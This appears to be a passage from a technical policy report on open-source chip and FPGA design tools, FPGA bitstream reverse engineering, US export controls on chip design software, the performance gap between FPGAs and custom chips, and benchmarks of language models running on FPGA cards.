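Synthesis seems to be the weakest step in the open-source flow. *Invited* (2026), a benchmarking paper, tested combinations of open and commercial tools on an encryption circuit. Using Yosys for synthesis and commercial tools for every other step noticeably increased the circuit's power consumption. Using open tools for the clock tree and routing made a smaller difference.

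The Basilisk chip is the best demonstration of the open flow. Sauter, Benz and colleagues built it around CVA6, the simple open core, using open tools and IHP's open kit (*Basilisk*, 2025). They wrote a new front end so that Yosys could read industrial source code. This and better optimisation cut the area of the logic gates by more than a third and raised the predicted clock speed from 33 to 77 MHz. The manufactured chip ran at 62 MHz at its normal voltage. Adjusted for the process, its longest path was about 11% longer than that of a related chip made with commercial tools. At 34 square millimetres, Basilisk was the largest fully open design as of 2026, according to *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026).

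Basilisk has very little computing power by AI standards. If its core finishes one 64-bit multiply-add per clock cycle, it reaches about 0.008 TPP, and matching an H100 would take about two million Basilisk chips. An AI accelerator made on the same process would do much better, since Basilisk is a general-purpose processor.

The most advanced process on which these projects document working silicon is 130 nanometres. OpenROAD advertises over 600 "silicon-ready tapeouts" for technologies down to 12 nanometres, but its developers write elsewhere that the 600 came through programmes run by Google and Efabless, which mainly used SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. The 12-nanometre result that *The OpenROAD Project* describes is a layout from July 2020 that broke no manufacturing rules, which is well short of a working chip.

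### Secret formats and the volunteers who document them

For FPGAs, the hardest step to replace is the last one, generating the bitstream. Xilinx publishes the outer structure of its bitstreams, such as the headers and checksums, but not which bit controls which switch. Other makers are similarly secretive.

Keeping the bitstream format secret protects the maker's technology, because a full description would reveal a lot about how the FPGA works. It also protects customers, since anyone who understands the format can start to reconstruct a circuit from its bitstream and copy it. And it keeps customers dependent on the maker's software. NLnet's *Apicula GW5A 60k & 138k* gives avoiding this lock-in as the reason for funding open tools. *SoK*, a survey of hardware reverse engineering by Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), notes that some makers also try to prohibit bitstream analysis through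 licence terms.

Volunteers work out an FPGA's file format by building many small designs with the maker's software and comparing the resulting files. If two designs differ in a single setting, the bits that differ between their files probably control it. An FPGA repeats a few kinds of tile many times, so a result for one tile usually holds for others of the same kind. Maló needed about 7,000 runs of ISE for the Spartan-3E, at about a minute each, or about five days of computer time. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote the project's software under Maló's direction.

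The formats of newer chips are harder to work out. According to Karadağ and colleagues, ISE often let researchers change one element at a time, but its successor, Vivado, does not. They also found that academic studies claiming to have recovered an entire format had tested their results only on very small designs. They consider volunteer projects such as IceStorm and X-Ray incomplete but the only usable options.

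The table shows how far the main projects have got. Sizes are in logic elements. A logic element is roughly one lookup table and one flip-flop, although makers count them differently. Most of the sizes come from Gu (2025), *All Open Source Toolchain for ZYNQ 7000 SoCs*.

| Project | FPGA family | Largest supported device | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IceStorm | Lattice iCE40 | 8,000 | Some variants |
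| Trellis | Lattice ECP5 | 85,000 | None listed by Gu |
| Apicula | Gowin | About 25,000 | Only early support for 60,000 and 138,000 |
| Silinx (Maló) | Xilinx Spartan-3E and Spartan-6 | About 44,000 | Some clock settings on Spartan-6 |
| X-Ray, with the openXC7 tools | Xilinx 7 series | 480,000 | Format not fully documented |
| U-Ray | Xilinx UltraScale and UltraScale+ | None complete | Most target chips not yet chosen |

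The smaller devices can do useful work. In *Yosys+nextpnr*, Shah, Hung and colleagues (2019) used open tools to run a low-power neural-network accelerator and a Linux-booting processor on Lattice chips. Other projects cover Lattice's Nexus family, Cologne Chip's GateMate and, experimentally, the Cyclone V from Intel's former FPGA business.

But the largest FPGAs are far bigger than any that fully open tools support. AMD lists 18.5 million logic cells for its VP1902, a chip that engineers use to test processor designs before manufacture. That is almost 40 times as many as in the largest 7-series device that openXC7 supports. The VP1902's predecessor, an UltraScale+ chip, has about half as many cells as the VP1902, which is still nearly 20 times as many as the 7-series device. An experimental version of nextpnr supports UltraScale+, but ecosyste.ms' *nextpnr-xilinx* shows that it relies on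 AMD's Vivado software to write the bitstream. Open placement and routing are little help to an evader who still needs AMD's software to produce the final file.

### Controls in software and controls in silicon

If AMD's software refused to build any design with a large grid of multiply-add units, someone with a 7-series FPGA could avoid the check by building the design with openXC7. A check inside the FPGA would still apply, because the chip's own circuits load every bitstream, whichever program produced it. In many FPGAs, these circuits can already decrypt and authenticate bitstreams.

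A software check would work better on the largest FPGAs, because there is no complete open alternative to the vendor's design software for them. But people could keep using the copies of that software they already have. ISE still builds Spartan designs 13 years after its last update. So a check added to a new version would be hard to avoid only on future chips that older versions don't support. The check would also have to distinguish AI from radio and video processing, which use many of the same multiply-add circuits.

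### Cutting off the commercial tools

The United States has tried a blunter control on custom chips by restricting the software used to design them. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to do business in China. The three companies had more than 70% of the Chinese market for chip design software, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Siemens's letter from the department was dated 23 May (Ma and Zhong, 2025, *US lifts chip design export curbs on China*), and Synopsys received its letter on 29 May (Synopsys, 2025). Commerce withdrew the restrictions on 2 July.

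Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the ban as a response to Beijing's slow approval of rare-earth exports. The ban's aim had little to do with controlling what chips compute, and Washington lifted it as part of a trade deal. A restriction that a government may trade away within six weeks is a poor basis for a long-term agreement on AI chips.

The ban took effect quickly. Synopsys later wrote that it was working to "restore access" to its products in China, which suggests that existing customers had lost some access too. But the ban ended too soon to show how well Chinese designers could manage without the software. Designing a chip often takes more than a year. In October 2026 Synopsys's chief product officer said that chipmakers now have to finish in under a year, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026). A team in the middle of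 a project could probably have absorbed a delay of a few weeks.

The US has not returned to the idea since. The November 2026 rule on advanced chips tightened requirements for data centres, foundries and packaging firms, but its summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists no new restriction on design software. Synopsys is looking for Chinese AI labs to help it build AI design tools for the Chinese market, similar to those it is developing with OpenAI.

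The effect of a lasting ban on commercial design software would depend on the process. At 130 nanometres, a designer could switch to open tools and accept a larger, less efficient chip. From 65 down to 28 nanometres, the effect is less certain because open tools support some processes, but the designer would still need a confidential kit. At advanced nodes, a ban would seriously set back anyone without a substitute, but those chips already depend on a few factories that governments can watch. A ban would therefore give regulators the least control over chips from mature fabs, where they have the fewest other options.

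## How much performance an FPGA loses to a custom chip

A circuit takes up more area, runs slower and uses more power on an FPGA than in a custom chip, and the size of the gap depends heavily on what the circuit does. For each square millimetre of silicon, a general-purpose processor on an FPGA does roughly 1/400 as much work as a commercial processor. An image-recognition accelerator, which can use the FPGA's ready-made multipliers, does about 1/40 as much as a custom version.

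### Where the loss comes from

In a custom chip, an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, takes six transistors. An FPGA does the same job with a lookup table. A six-input table has 64 memory cells, one for each combination of inputs. At six transistors per cell, the table needs nearly 400 transistors, plus the circuit that selects the right cell. The real penalty is smaller because one table can replace several gates, but designs often leave much of a table unused.

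Wiring takes up even more space. In a custom chip, a connection between two gates is a strip of metal. An FPGA's maker can't know which connections a customer will want, so it includes many wires, switches to join them, and memory cells to store the switches' settings. In a design similar to the Virtex-E, an early Xilinx FPGA, the lookup tables and flip-flops occupied only 3.4% of the area of a logic cluster and its wiring, according to *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007). A custom chip needs roughly that much area for the same logic, so the FPGA version should be at least 100 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 29 times as large.

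The extra area also slows the circuit. Every switch on a signal's path adds delay, and the signal has to travel farther across the larger circuit. Wong, Betz and Rose (2014), in *Quantifying the Gap Between FPGA and Custom CMOS to Aid Microarchitectural Design*, estimated that a circuit with 23 times the area needs wires about √23 ≈ 4.8 times as long. A short FPGA connection was about nine times slower than a custom wire of the same length, and about 20 times slower after allowing for the extra distance. Long connections were about twice as slow for the same length and nine times as slow after the adjustment.

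Power use rises for similar reasons. Whenever a signal changes, the chip must charge or discharge the wire and everything attached to it, and an FPGA's wires are longer and have more transistors attached. The configuration memory also leaks a little current all the time. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, a 2025 proposal for custom AI chips, attributes most of an FPGA's power consumption to its wiring and configuration memory.

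An FPGA's ready-made multipliers and memories, called hard blocks, avoid much of this loss. A hard block's circuit is nearly as compact as it would be in a custom chip, and only its connections to the rest of the FPGA are programmable. A design that mostly multiplies and adds can therefore lose much less than one made of miscellaneous logic.

### The same circuits in both kinds of chip

Before 2007, estimates of the area penalty ranged from about 7 to 88 times. Some were based on rough gate counts and others on a single circuit. Kuon and Rose, at the University of Toronto, collected a large set of circuits from public libraries and university projects and built each one twice. One version was for the Stratix II, a 90-nanometre FPGA from Altera. The other was a custom layout for a 90-nanometre process from STMicroelectronics, using standard cells (a library of ready-made gates). They rejected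 any circuit whose two versions differed by more than 5% in register count, because the design software might have interpreted the source code differently.

Kuon and Rose then divided the FPGA's area, delay and power by the custom chip's.

| Parts of the FPGA that the circuit used | Area | Delay | Dynamic power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 35 | 3.4 to 4.6 | 14 |
| Logic and multipliers | 25 | 3.5 to 4.6 | 12 |
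| Logic and memories | 33 | 3.5 to 4.8 | 14 |
| Logic, multipliers and memories | 18 | 3.0 to 4.1 | 7.1 |

These figures are averages, and for logic alone the area ratio ranged from 17 to 54. The lower delay figure in each row is for Altera's fastest FPGAs and the higher one is for its slowest. The slow chips probably give the fairer comparison, because Altera tests its FPGAs and sells them by speed, while designers of custom chips usually have to allow for the worst chips that come off the production line.

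Hard blocks made circuits much smaller but hardly any faster. The blocks sit at fixed positions, so signals may have to take a longer route to reach them. Their sizes are also fixed, so a circuit that needed 5-bit multiplication gained little from the smallest Stratix II multiplier, which handles 9-bit numbers.

Dynamic power is the power a chip uses when its signals change. Kuon and Rose compared both versions at 33 MHz, where each did the same work in the same time, so the ratio of 14 also applies to the energy per calculation. They could not settle the ratio for leakage, which was 87 under typical conditions and about 5 under the worst conditions. The extra energy use would make a hidden cluster of FPGAs easier to detect than a cluster of similar custom chips doing the same work.

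An FPGA compares best with a custom chip when a design uses every part of the FPGA. Kuon and Rose assumed that logic would take 35 times the area it takes in a custom chip, large memories the same area, and other hard blocks twice the area. On those assumptions, a fully used Stratix II would take about 4.7 times the area of a custom chip. But few designs need logic, memory and multipliers in exactly the proportions the manufacturer chose. The measured ratios also somewhat favor FPGAs, because they count only the parts each circuit used, while a buyer has to pay for the whole chip.

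Better FPGA design could narrow the gap, but probably not close it. For his doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Navigating the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, Kuon (2007) built a tool that automatically adjusts the size of an FPGA's transistors, and used it to explore many possible architectures. The useful designs differed by a factor of 2.1 in delay and 2.0 in area, and improving one generally made the other worse.

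### Whole processors

Wong and colleagues compared FPGA and custom-chip versions of four complete commercial processors: two Sun server cores, whose source code is public, and Intel's Atom and Nehalem. They built the Sun cores for a 65-nanometre Stratix III FPGA and took the FPGA results for the Intel cores from earlier papers. For the commercial chips, they measured areas from photographs of the silicon and used the highest clock speed on sale, adjusting both to a 65-nanometre process. The FPGA versions took up 17 to 27 times the area of the custom versions. For the three cores with a usable speed measurement, the delay was 18 to 26 times as long.

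Atom was a small, low-power core for cheap laptops. Even without its second-level cache, it filled 85% of the largest Virtex-5, Xilinx's biggest 65-nanometre FPGA. Nehalem, a high-performance core for desktops and servers, needed about three times the capacity of that FPGA. Engineers split it across five FPGAs and sent signals between them in turns because there were too few connections to send them all at once. The FPGA version ran at 520 kHz, thousands of times slower than the processor Intel sold.

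FPGAs have grown a lot since then. The largest Virtex-5 had about 330,000 logic cells. Judging by logic cells alone, AMD's VP1902 could hold about 65 Atom cores, and even the largest device that the free openXC7 tools support should have room for one. Size is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to putting a decent processor on an FPGA, but the processor would still run slower than on a custom chip.

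The penalty varies widely among the parts of a processor. It is especially large for multiplexers, which select one of several signals, and associative memories, which compare a search term with all of their entries at once.

| Building block | Area ratio | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Simple memory, as in a cache | 2 to 5 | 7 to 10 |
| Adder | 4.5 to 7 | 15 to 20 |
| Multiplier | 4.5 to 7 | Up to about that of a whole processor |
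| Multiplexer | Over 100 | Under 20 in groups, 40 to 75 for small isolated ones |
| Associative memory | 100 to 210 | About 15 |
| Whole processor | 17 to 27 | 18 to 26 |

An FPGA has permanent circuits for the first three, but designers have to build multiplexers and associative memories from general-purpose logic. To estimate how much space multiplexers take up, Wong and colleagues used the FPGA's own logic to copy the multiplexers inside one Stratix III logic element. The copy took up about 52 logic elements, and allowing for the surrounding wiring doubled the estimate to 104.

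The most sophisticated cores don't seem to lose more on an FPGA than simpler ones, even though they use multiplexers and associative memories to run instructions out of order. Nehalem's area ratio was similar to those of the three simpler cores, probably because these circuits make up only a small part of Nehalem. Someone choosing among open cores therefore has no particular reason to reject an advanced one like XiangShan, as long as it fits.

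A core designed specifically for FPGAs can avoid some of the penalty. Wong and colleagues recommend small associative memories and large, simple caches, because memory takes up relatively little area on an FPGA. They also suggest using more pipeline stages, the steps each instruction passes through. In a standard model, the best number of stages is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the processor's total logic delay to the delay of one register. Going from custom silicon to an FPGA multiplies the logic delay by about 22 and the register delay by about 15, so the best pipeline has about √(22 ÷ 15) ≈ 1.2 times as many stages.

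### What the two losses add up to

A circuit that is both larger and slower loses twice over. An owner could try to make up for slow circuits by running many copies side by side, but fewer copies fit on each chip. The loss in work done per unit of silicon is therefore

area ratio × delay ratio.

For a processor, the loss is about 20 × 20 = 400, or 300 to 700 across the ranges Wong and colleagues reported. For plain logic, Kuon and Rose's figures give 35 × 3.5 ≈ 120. For circuits that use both multipliers and memories, the loss is 18 × 3.0 = 54 on the fastest FPGAs.

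The calculation assumes that the work divides perfectly among the copies, but many programs don't divide well. Extra silicon doesn't speed up a single stream of instructions, so the user waits about 20 times as long.

Processors come out worse on speed mainly because the studies compared FPGAs with different kinds of custom chip. Kuon and Rose used software to generate their custom chip designs automatically from a library of standard cells. Companies such as Intel put much more effort into their processors and optimise critical circuits by hand. Wong and colleagues cite an estimate that this makes a chip three to eight times as fast as one built from standard cells. Multiplying that by Kuon and Rose's delay ratio of 3.0 to 3.5 gives 9 to 28, which includes the 18 to 26 that Wong and colleagues found. Processor designers also often accept a larger circuit for more speed, which may explain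 why processors had slightly lower area ratios than plain logic.

The relevant ratio depends on the alternative to the FPGA. Someone choosing between an FPGA and an ordinary retail processor should expect the FPGA to lose by a factor of about 400. A group ordering its own chip from a foundry would almost certainly use standard cells, so the lower figures apply. Free design software would narrow the gap further, because it produces larger chip layouts.

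Both studies compare chips made on similar processes, but an evader might have to choose between a modern FPGA and a custom chip made on an older process. Wong and colleagues assume that each new generation of manufacturing halves a circuit's area, and they cite reductions in gate delay of 23% to 29%. Together, these changes would let the same area of silicon do 2.6 to 2.8 times as much work. Five generations would multiply the work by at least 2.6⁵ ≈ 120, enough to cancel the FPGA's loss for plain logic. On these assumptions, a 22-nanometre FPGA would roughly match a 130-nanometre custom chip of the same size. Real improvements have been smaller, but AMD sells FPGAs made on newer 16- and 7-nanometre processes. A small group whose reliance on open design tools limited it to a 130-nanometre process could well get more computing from an FPGA it bought than from its own chip.

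Neither study covers the newest transistors. *Pipeline Stage Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations* (2025) points out that the early comparisons predate modern FinFETs, the upright transistors in advanced chips. The ratios may change slowly, however. Kuon and Rose cite earlier work in which a lookup table was 12 to 14 times slower than a custom gate, and that ratio stayed fairly constant from 250 to 90 nanometres.

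### Neural-network accelerators

The ratios for processors are a poor guide to AI accelerators, because these consist largely of multipliers and memories. Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz (2018), in *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure*, measured the gap for inference with convolutional networks, the standard type for recognising images at the time. They implemented three published accelerator designs, each for three networks, on an Arria 10, a 20-nanometre FPGA from Intel. They then compared the results with 28-nanometre standard-cell layouts of the same designs.

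The FPGA versions took up 8.7 times the area on average and were 2.8 to 6.3 times slower, or 4.3 times on average, so the combined loss was about 37 times (8.7 × 4.3). The true figure is probably somewhat higher. The FPGA was made on a newer process, which reduced the speed gap. Boutros and colleagues also had to estimate its area by scaling down figures for an older FPGA, and they describe the result as possibly optimistic.

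The memory buffers took up only about three to five times the area of custom ones. Surprisingly, the convolution engine, which does most of the multiplying, took up 13 to 31 times the area, mainly because the designs fitted the hard blocks poorly. Each block contained adders as well as multipliers, but two of the three designs could use only the multipliers and had to do their additions in ordinary logic. The third, based on an Intel design, fitted 72% of its engine's logic into hard blocks, compared with 32% and 35% for the others, and its engine had the lowest area ratio, 13.

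More and better hard blocks would help a great deal. Boutros and colleagues cite an estimate that even an FPGA meant for heavy arithmetic devoted only 5% of its core area to multiplier blocks. Manufacturers have since added blocks designed for the low-precision arithmetic of AI, so newer FPGAs should handle it better.

Slow memory can narrow the speed gap between FPGAs and custom chips. The average gap of 4.3 times assumes that data always arrives on time. When Boutros and colleagues assumed a single bank of DDR4 memory, which supplies 17 gigabytes per second, the gap fell to 2.0 times because the custom chips spent more of their time waiting for data. An evader could not count on the same narrowing against an H100, whose memory is about 200 times as fast.

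Comparing the same design on both chips also understates the custom chip's advantage, because its designer would use the spare area for more multipliers. Boutros and colleagues note that Google's first TPU had almost 17 times as many multiply-add units as Microsoft's Catapult V1, an FPGA accelerator, and ran at 3.5 times the clock speed. That gives the TPU about 60 times the peak arithmetic throughput.

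An FPGA can recover a little of the lost performance if its circuit is designed for a single model. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* describes a test of one artificial neuron with 64 multipliers. A general version, which could load any weights, took 1,425 lookup tables, while a version with the weights built into the circuit took 788. If the model changes, the owner can load a new bitstream. But building in the weights would save more on a custom chip, where the paper projects almost five times fewer gates.

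### When an FPGA compares well

Some recent comparisons are much more favorable to FPGAs. *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (Sudarshan, Arora and Chhabria, 2026) estimates the lifetime carbon emissions of different kinds of chip. It uses ratios from earlier studies for the silicon area and power an FPGA needs to match another chip's performance. Because performance is equal, each area ratio already includes the FPGA's loss of speed.

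| Task | Compared with | FPGA area ÷ other chip | FPGA power ÷ other chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | Custom chip | 4 | 3 |
| Image processing | Custom chip | 7.4 | 1.25 |
| Encryption | Custom chip | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent neural network, tuned for speed | GPU | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Recurrent neural network, tuned for energy | GPU | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Particle tracking | GPU | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Random-number generation | Ordinary processor | 2.8 | 0.005 |
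| Signal filtering | Ordinary processor | 2.4 | 0.011 |

The ratio of 4 for neural networks is far below the 37 implied by Boutros and colleagues. The custom chips behind the ratio of 4 were flexible accelerators built to run many applications, while the FPGA could load a circuit tailored to one. The GPU figures come from recurrent networks, which process data one step at a time and so make it hard to keep a GPU busy. Sudarshan and colleagues note that GPUs are typically underused on these tasks. Training a large model keeps a GPU much busier, so the FPGA would compare less well.

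FPGA makers also cannot overcome the area penalty just by making larger chips. Sudarshan and colleagues list Intel's Agilex 7 at 550 square millimetres and the H100 at 814, which is close to the largest area that standard chipmaking equipment can print in one exposure. An FPGA larger than that limit has to consist of several pieces of silicon, and a big job has to run on many FPGAs.

However, FPGAs have the advantage of being reusable. For a neural-network application, the FPGA caused 164% more emissions than a custom chip if it did only one job, but 46% fewer if it did five jobs in succession. The calculation assumes that each new job requires a new custom chip. This is reasonable for highly specialised chips but not for a programmable AI accelerator, which can run many different models. An evader would similarly benefit from being able to change designs without another tapeout.

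The last two rows of the table show how an FPGA can beat a processor despite its handicap. For random numbers, the FPGA used 1/200 as much power as the processor because its circuits did the job directly, without fetching and decoding instructions. An FPGA loses this advantage when it is configured to work as a processor, because it then has to fetch and decode instructions too.

### A general-purpose computer on an FPGA

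A soft core is a processor built from an FPGA's configurable circuits. *Minimum RISC-V* (2026) reports that a minimal version of AMD's MicroBlaze V soft core takes 823 to 1,765 lookup tables, although research cores often need several thousand. Any of these would fit easily on an FPGA that free tools support.

FPGA clock speeds are usually in the tens or low hundreds of megahertz. *basic_RV32s* (2025) developed a simple core for teaching and tested it at 50 MHz. On a standard benchmark, the core completed 646,640 instructions in 1,043,092 clock cycles, or about 31 million instructions per second. VexRiscv, a popular open core, reaches 200 MHz using 1,935 lookup tables. Its published score on CoreMark, a small test of everyday processor tasks, is 2.57 per MHz, or about 510 repetitions of the test per second at 200 MHz.

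AI agents can now design competitive soft cores. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent-designed core completed 8,000 repetitions of the CoreMark benchmark in 10.95 seconds, or about 730 per second. That is around 40% more than VexRiscv, even though VexRiscv was measured on a faster grade of FPGA. But the two tests also used different compiler settings and memory arrangements. The new core kept the whole test program in the FPGA's internal memory, so it avoided the waits for external memory chips that a full computer would have.

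Much higher clock speeds are possible, but they don't make a single program run much faster. *Minimum RISC-V* describes an array of cores that reached up to 737 MHz by switching to a different program thread on every clock cycle. With eight threads, each would run at only about 92 MHz. Arrays can also take up a lot of the FPGA. One 36-processor system used 395,000 of the 1,186,000 lookup tables on a very large FPGA, or about 11,000 per processor.

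An advanced core would do more work in each cycle. The delay ratios for whole processors imply that XiangShan's Nanhu core would run at roughly 100 to 140 MHz on an FPGA, down from 2.5 GHz, and score 1.0 to 1.4 on SPEC CPU2006. These estimates may be too high, because large cores designed for custom chips often run slower than that on FPGAs. A score of 1 is the speed of SPEC's reference machine, a 1997 Sun workstation. Alibaba's C950 is 50 to 70 times as fast as Nanhu would be on an FPGA.

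The result would feel like a late-1990s computer with far more memory. It could run Linux and handle writing, email, simple programming and small web servers. Modern websites would be very slow, since a page that kept the C950 busy for one second would take about a minute. External memory would be less of a problem, because Wong and colleagues found it only slightly slower with an FPGA than with an ordinary processor. The owner could also add dedicated circuits for jobs such as encryption or video decoding, which would do them much faster than software on the soft core.

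If governments required controls in every computing device, a determined person could still use a machine like this to write and encrypt messages without those controls. It would be almost useless for AI. A VexRiscv core that performed one 32-bit operation per clock cycle would have 0.0064 TPP, so matching one H100 would take about 2.5 million of these cores.

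## Running large AI models on FPGAs

A single FPGA card can generate text from a language model with 8 billion parameters faster than most people read, but training the same model from scratch would take thousands of cards a year. Memory speed mainly limits text generation for one user, while arithmetic speed limits training, and FPGAs are much further behind on arithmetic.

### What limits text generation

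Neural networks lose less efficiency on an FPGA than ordinary programs do because most of their work is multiplying and adding, which the FPGA's hard blocks do efficiently.

A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decode it writes the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *FlexLLM*, profiled a 1-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100. Prefill kept the arithmetic units busy, but during decode they mostly waited for memory. For every new token, the chip has to read all the weights the model uses, and with one user it uses each weight only once before reading the next. So

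tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token.

Engineers can raise this ceiling through quantisation, or storing each weight in fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each takes up 4 GB. The high-bandwidth memory on AMD's U280 and U55C cards delivers 460 GB per second, so each card can produce at most 460 ÷ 4 = 115 tokens per second. The limit for an H100 is about 840. The bandwidths in the table come from *CD-LLM* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025), except the H100's.

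| Device | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling for one user, 8 billion 4-bit weights (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| AMD U250 (FPGA) | 77 | 19 |
| AMD U280 or U55C (FPGA) | 460 | 115 |
| AMD V80 (FPGA) | 820 | 205 |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 (gaming GPU, 2020) | 936 | 234 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 2,040 | 510 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3,350 | 840 |

With one user, then, the H100 is only about four times as fast as a V80. The gap grows quickly when a server handles several requests at once, as a batch. The chip reads each weight once for the whole batch, so arithmetic becomes the limit. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion for this model. *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) puts the V80's 16-bit peak at 5.3 trillion operations per second at the clock speed its design reached. That allows about 330 tokens per second in total, which is too few to serve even two users at full speed.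 The H100's peak allows about 62,000, or nearly 190 times as many.

Long prompts cause the same problem, because prefill also needs a lot of arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a U280 could take over an hour to process a prompt of 64,000 tokens, even with their small model. They make prefill up to 23 times faster by compressing the text in segments, but this risks losing detail. An FPGA is therefore much better suited to short questions with long answers than to an AI agent that reads a large code base.

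### Results on one card

*Cruella* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B on a U55C. Much of the model was stored in a 4-bit format and the rest at 16 bits, so the card had to read 6.73 GB per token. That lowers the maximum possible speed from 115 to 68 tokens per second. The card fell short of that, at 36.8, partly because some steps, such as choosing the next token, take time without reading any weights. It used about 1.8 joules per token.

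An Nvidia A40, a GPU from 2020, was 2.1 times as fast on the same model. It has only 1.5 times the FPGA's memory bandwidth, but it used a larger share of it. Across six models and various text lengths, the A40 used between 0.92 and 2.01 times as much energy per token as the FPGA, so the FPGA usually saved energy, though much less when the text was long. The FPGA also fell further behind on speed as the text got longer. On average, the A40 was 2.7 times as fast with 512 tokens of text and 4.2 times as fast with 16,000.

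The same card also ran GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters. The model uses only some of its weights for each token, so the card reads fewer bytes per token than it does for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. All the weights still have to fit in the card's memory, and the U55C has 16 GB.

Yang and colleagues' design reads a prompt one token at a time, so a 1,000-token prompt would take roughly 20 to 30 seconds to process before the answer began.

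Several other groups report that an FPGA beat a GPU. These claims are weaker than they first appear.

Zhang and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-1B on a U280, where it generated text on average 1.64 times as fast as on an A100. But the FPGA used mostly 4-bit weights and the GPU used 16-bit ones, so the GPU read about four times as much data. Against an A100 with 4-bit weights, the U280 used less energy for long answers. In that comparison, they report a speed advantage only for the newer V80, and they projected that result without running the design on the card. Quantisation also made the model noticeably worse, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 8.94 to 12.68.

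He et al. found that an A100 with up-to-date software generates text 2 to 6.4 times as fast as leading earlier FPGA designs. They try to regain the advantage for FPGAs with a design that replaces most multiplication with table lookups. The design approximates each pair of weights with one of 16 representative pairs and each pair of input values with one of 64, and stores the product of every combination in advance. To multiply, it finds the nearest representatives and looks up the answer. This suits FPGAs because they have many small memories spread across the chip.

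With Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, the V80 version generated text 1.1 times as fast as an A100 running the model with 4-bit weights, and used at most about a third of the energy. This is probably the best single-card result for FPGAs, but it depends on the model being small, because small 4-bit models leave much of an A100's memory bandwidth idle. He and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that with a 32-billion-parameter model, the V80 would run at 0.8 times the A100's speed. The conversion also lowered the small model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 33.1% to 30.8%.

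Other comparisons use an old GPU or handicap a newer one. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists FlightLLM, a well-known 2024 design, as six times as energy-efficient as a GPU, but that GPU was a V100S, from the generation before the A100, serving one user. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) reports 643 tokens per second on an FPGA against 407 on Nvidia's recent RTX 5090, with about a ninth of the energy. Both ran a custom model, the FPGA using integers and the GPU using 32-bit floating-point numbers. The 32-bit version was the fastest the project recorded on the GPU, so the speed comparison is fairer than the energy comparison, because lower precision could have reduced the GPU's energy use.

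*A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026) compares an FPGA with an H100. The test covered one layer of a model, for one user, and the H100 ran unoptimised reference code. The FPGA times were estimates from design software, and one of the larger configurations could not be wired up within the chip. The results are very weak evidence of how an FPGA would compare with an H100 running a whole model.

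### Larger models on several cards

A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 35 GB at 4 bits per weight, too much for one of these high-bandwidth cards. Ma and colleagues divided Llama-3.1-70B among nine FPGA cards. Eight U250s, which have slow memory but many multipliers, do the large matrix multiplications. One V80, which has faster memory, handles attention, the step that relates each new token to the earlier ones. The system alternates two halves of a batch between the two kinds of card to keep both busy.

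With 256 users at once, the nine cards produced 2,722 tokens per second, or about 11 per user. Eight A100s with 4-bit weights produced 3,836 tokens per second but used more energy, at 0.67 joules per token against 0.48 for the FPGAs. Most of the improvement over earlier FPGA systems came from using the chip more fully. Ma and colleagues turned spare memories and lookup tables into extra multipliers and ran the whole array at 600 MHz, which gave each U250 a peak of 60 trillion low-precision operations per second. FlightLLM reached 5.7 trillion on a U280. Better designs can therefore still get much more performance from existing cards.

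The result depends on having many users. The eight U250s have a combined memory bandwidth of 616 GB per second, so a single user could get at most about 18 tokens per second. Ma and colleagues also left out prefill, the processing of prompts, which they assume a separate GPU system would handle. Someone without GPUs would have to run prefill on the FPGAs too, and would generate fewer tokens.

An earlier version of the system used eight U55Cs instead of the U250s. *FMC-LLM* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it produced 563 tokens per second with no more than 50 milliseconds between a user's tokens, 13.7 times as many as two A100s. That implies the two A100s produced only 41 tokens per second, enough for about two users within that limit. The A100s could read a 4-bit copy of the model from memory in about 9 milliseconds, so they should have produced far more. They were probably running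 uncompressed weights.

A model can also run across several cheaper boards. *MCF* (2026) linked four small KR260 boards and ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 17.3 tokens per second. Communication between the boards used some of the power.

| System | Hardware | Model | Weights | Tokens per second | Joules per token | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | One U55C | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 and 16 bits | 37 | 1.8 | A40 was 2.1 times as fast |
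| Zhang and colleagues | One U280 | Llama-3.2-1B | 4 bits, attention at 8 | 144 | – | FPGA was 1.6 times as fast as a 16-bit A100 |
| *SymbolicLight V2* | One FPGA card | Custom | Integer | 643 | 0.044 | FPGA was 1.6 times as fast as a 32-bit RTX 5090 |
| Ma and colleagues, FMC-LLM | One V80, eight U55Cs | Llama-3.1-70B | – | 563 in total | – | FPGAs were 13.7 times as fast as two A100s |
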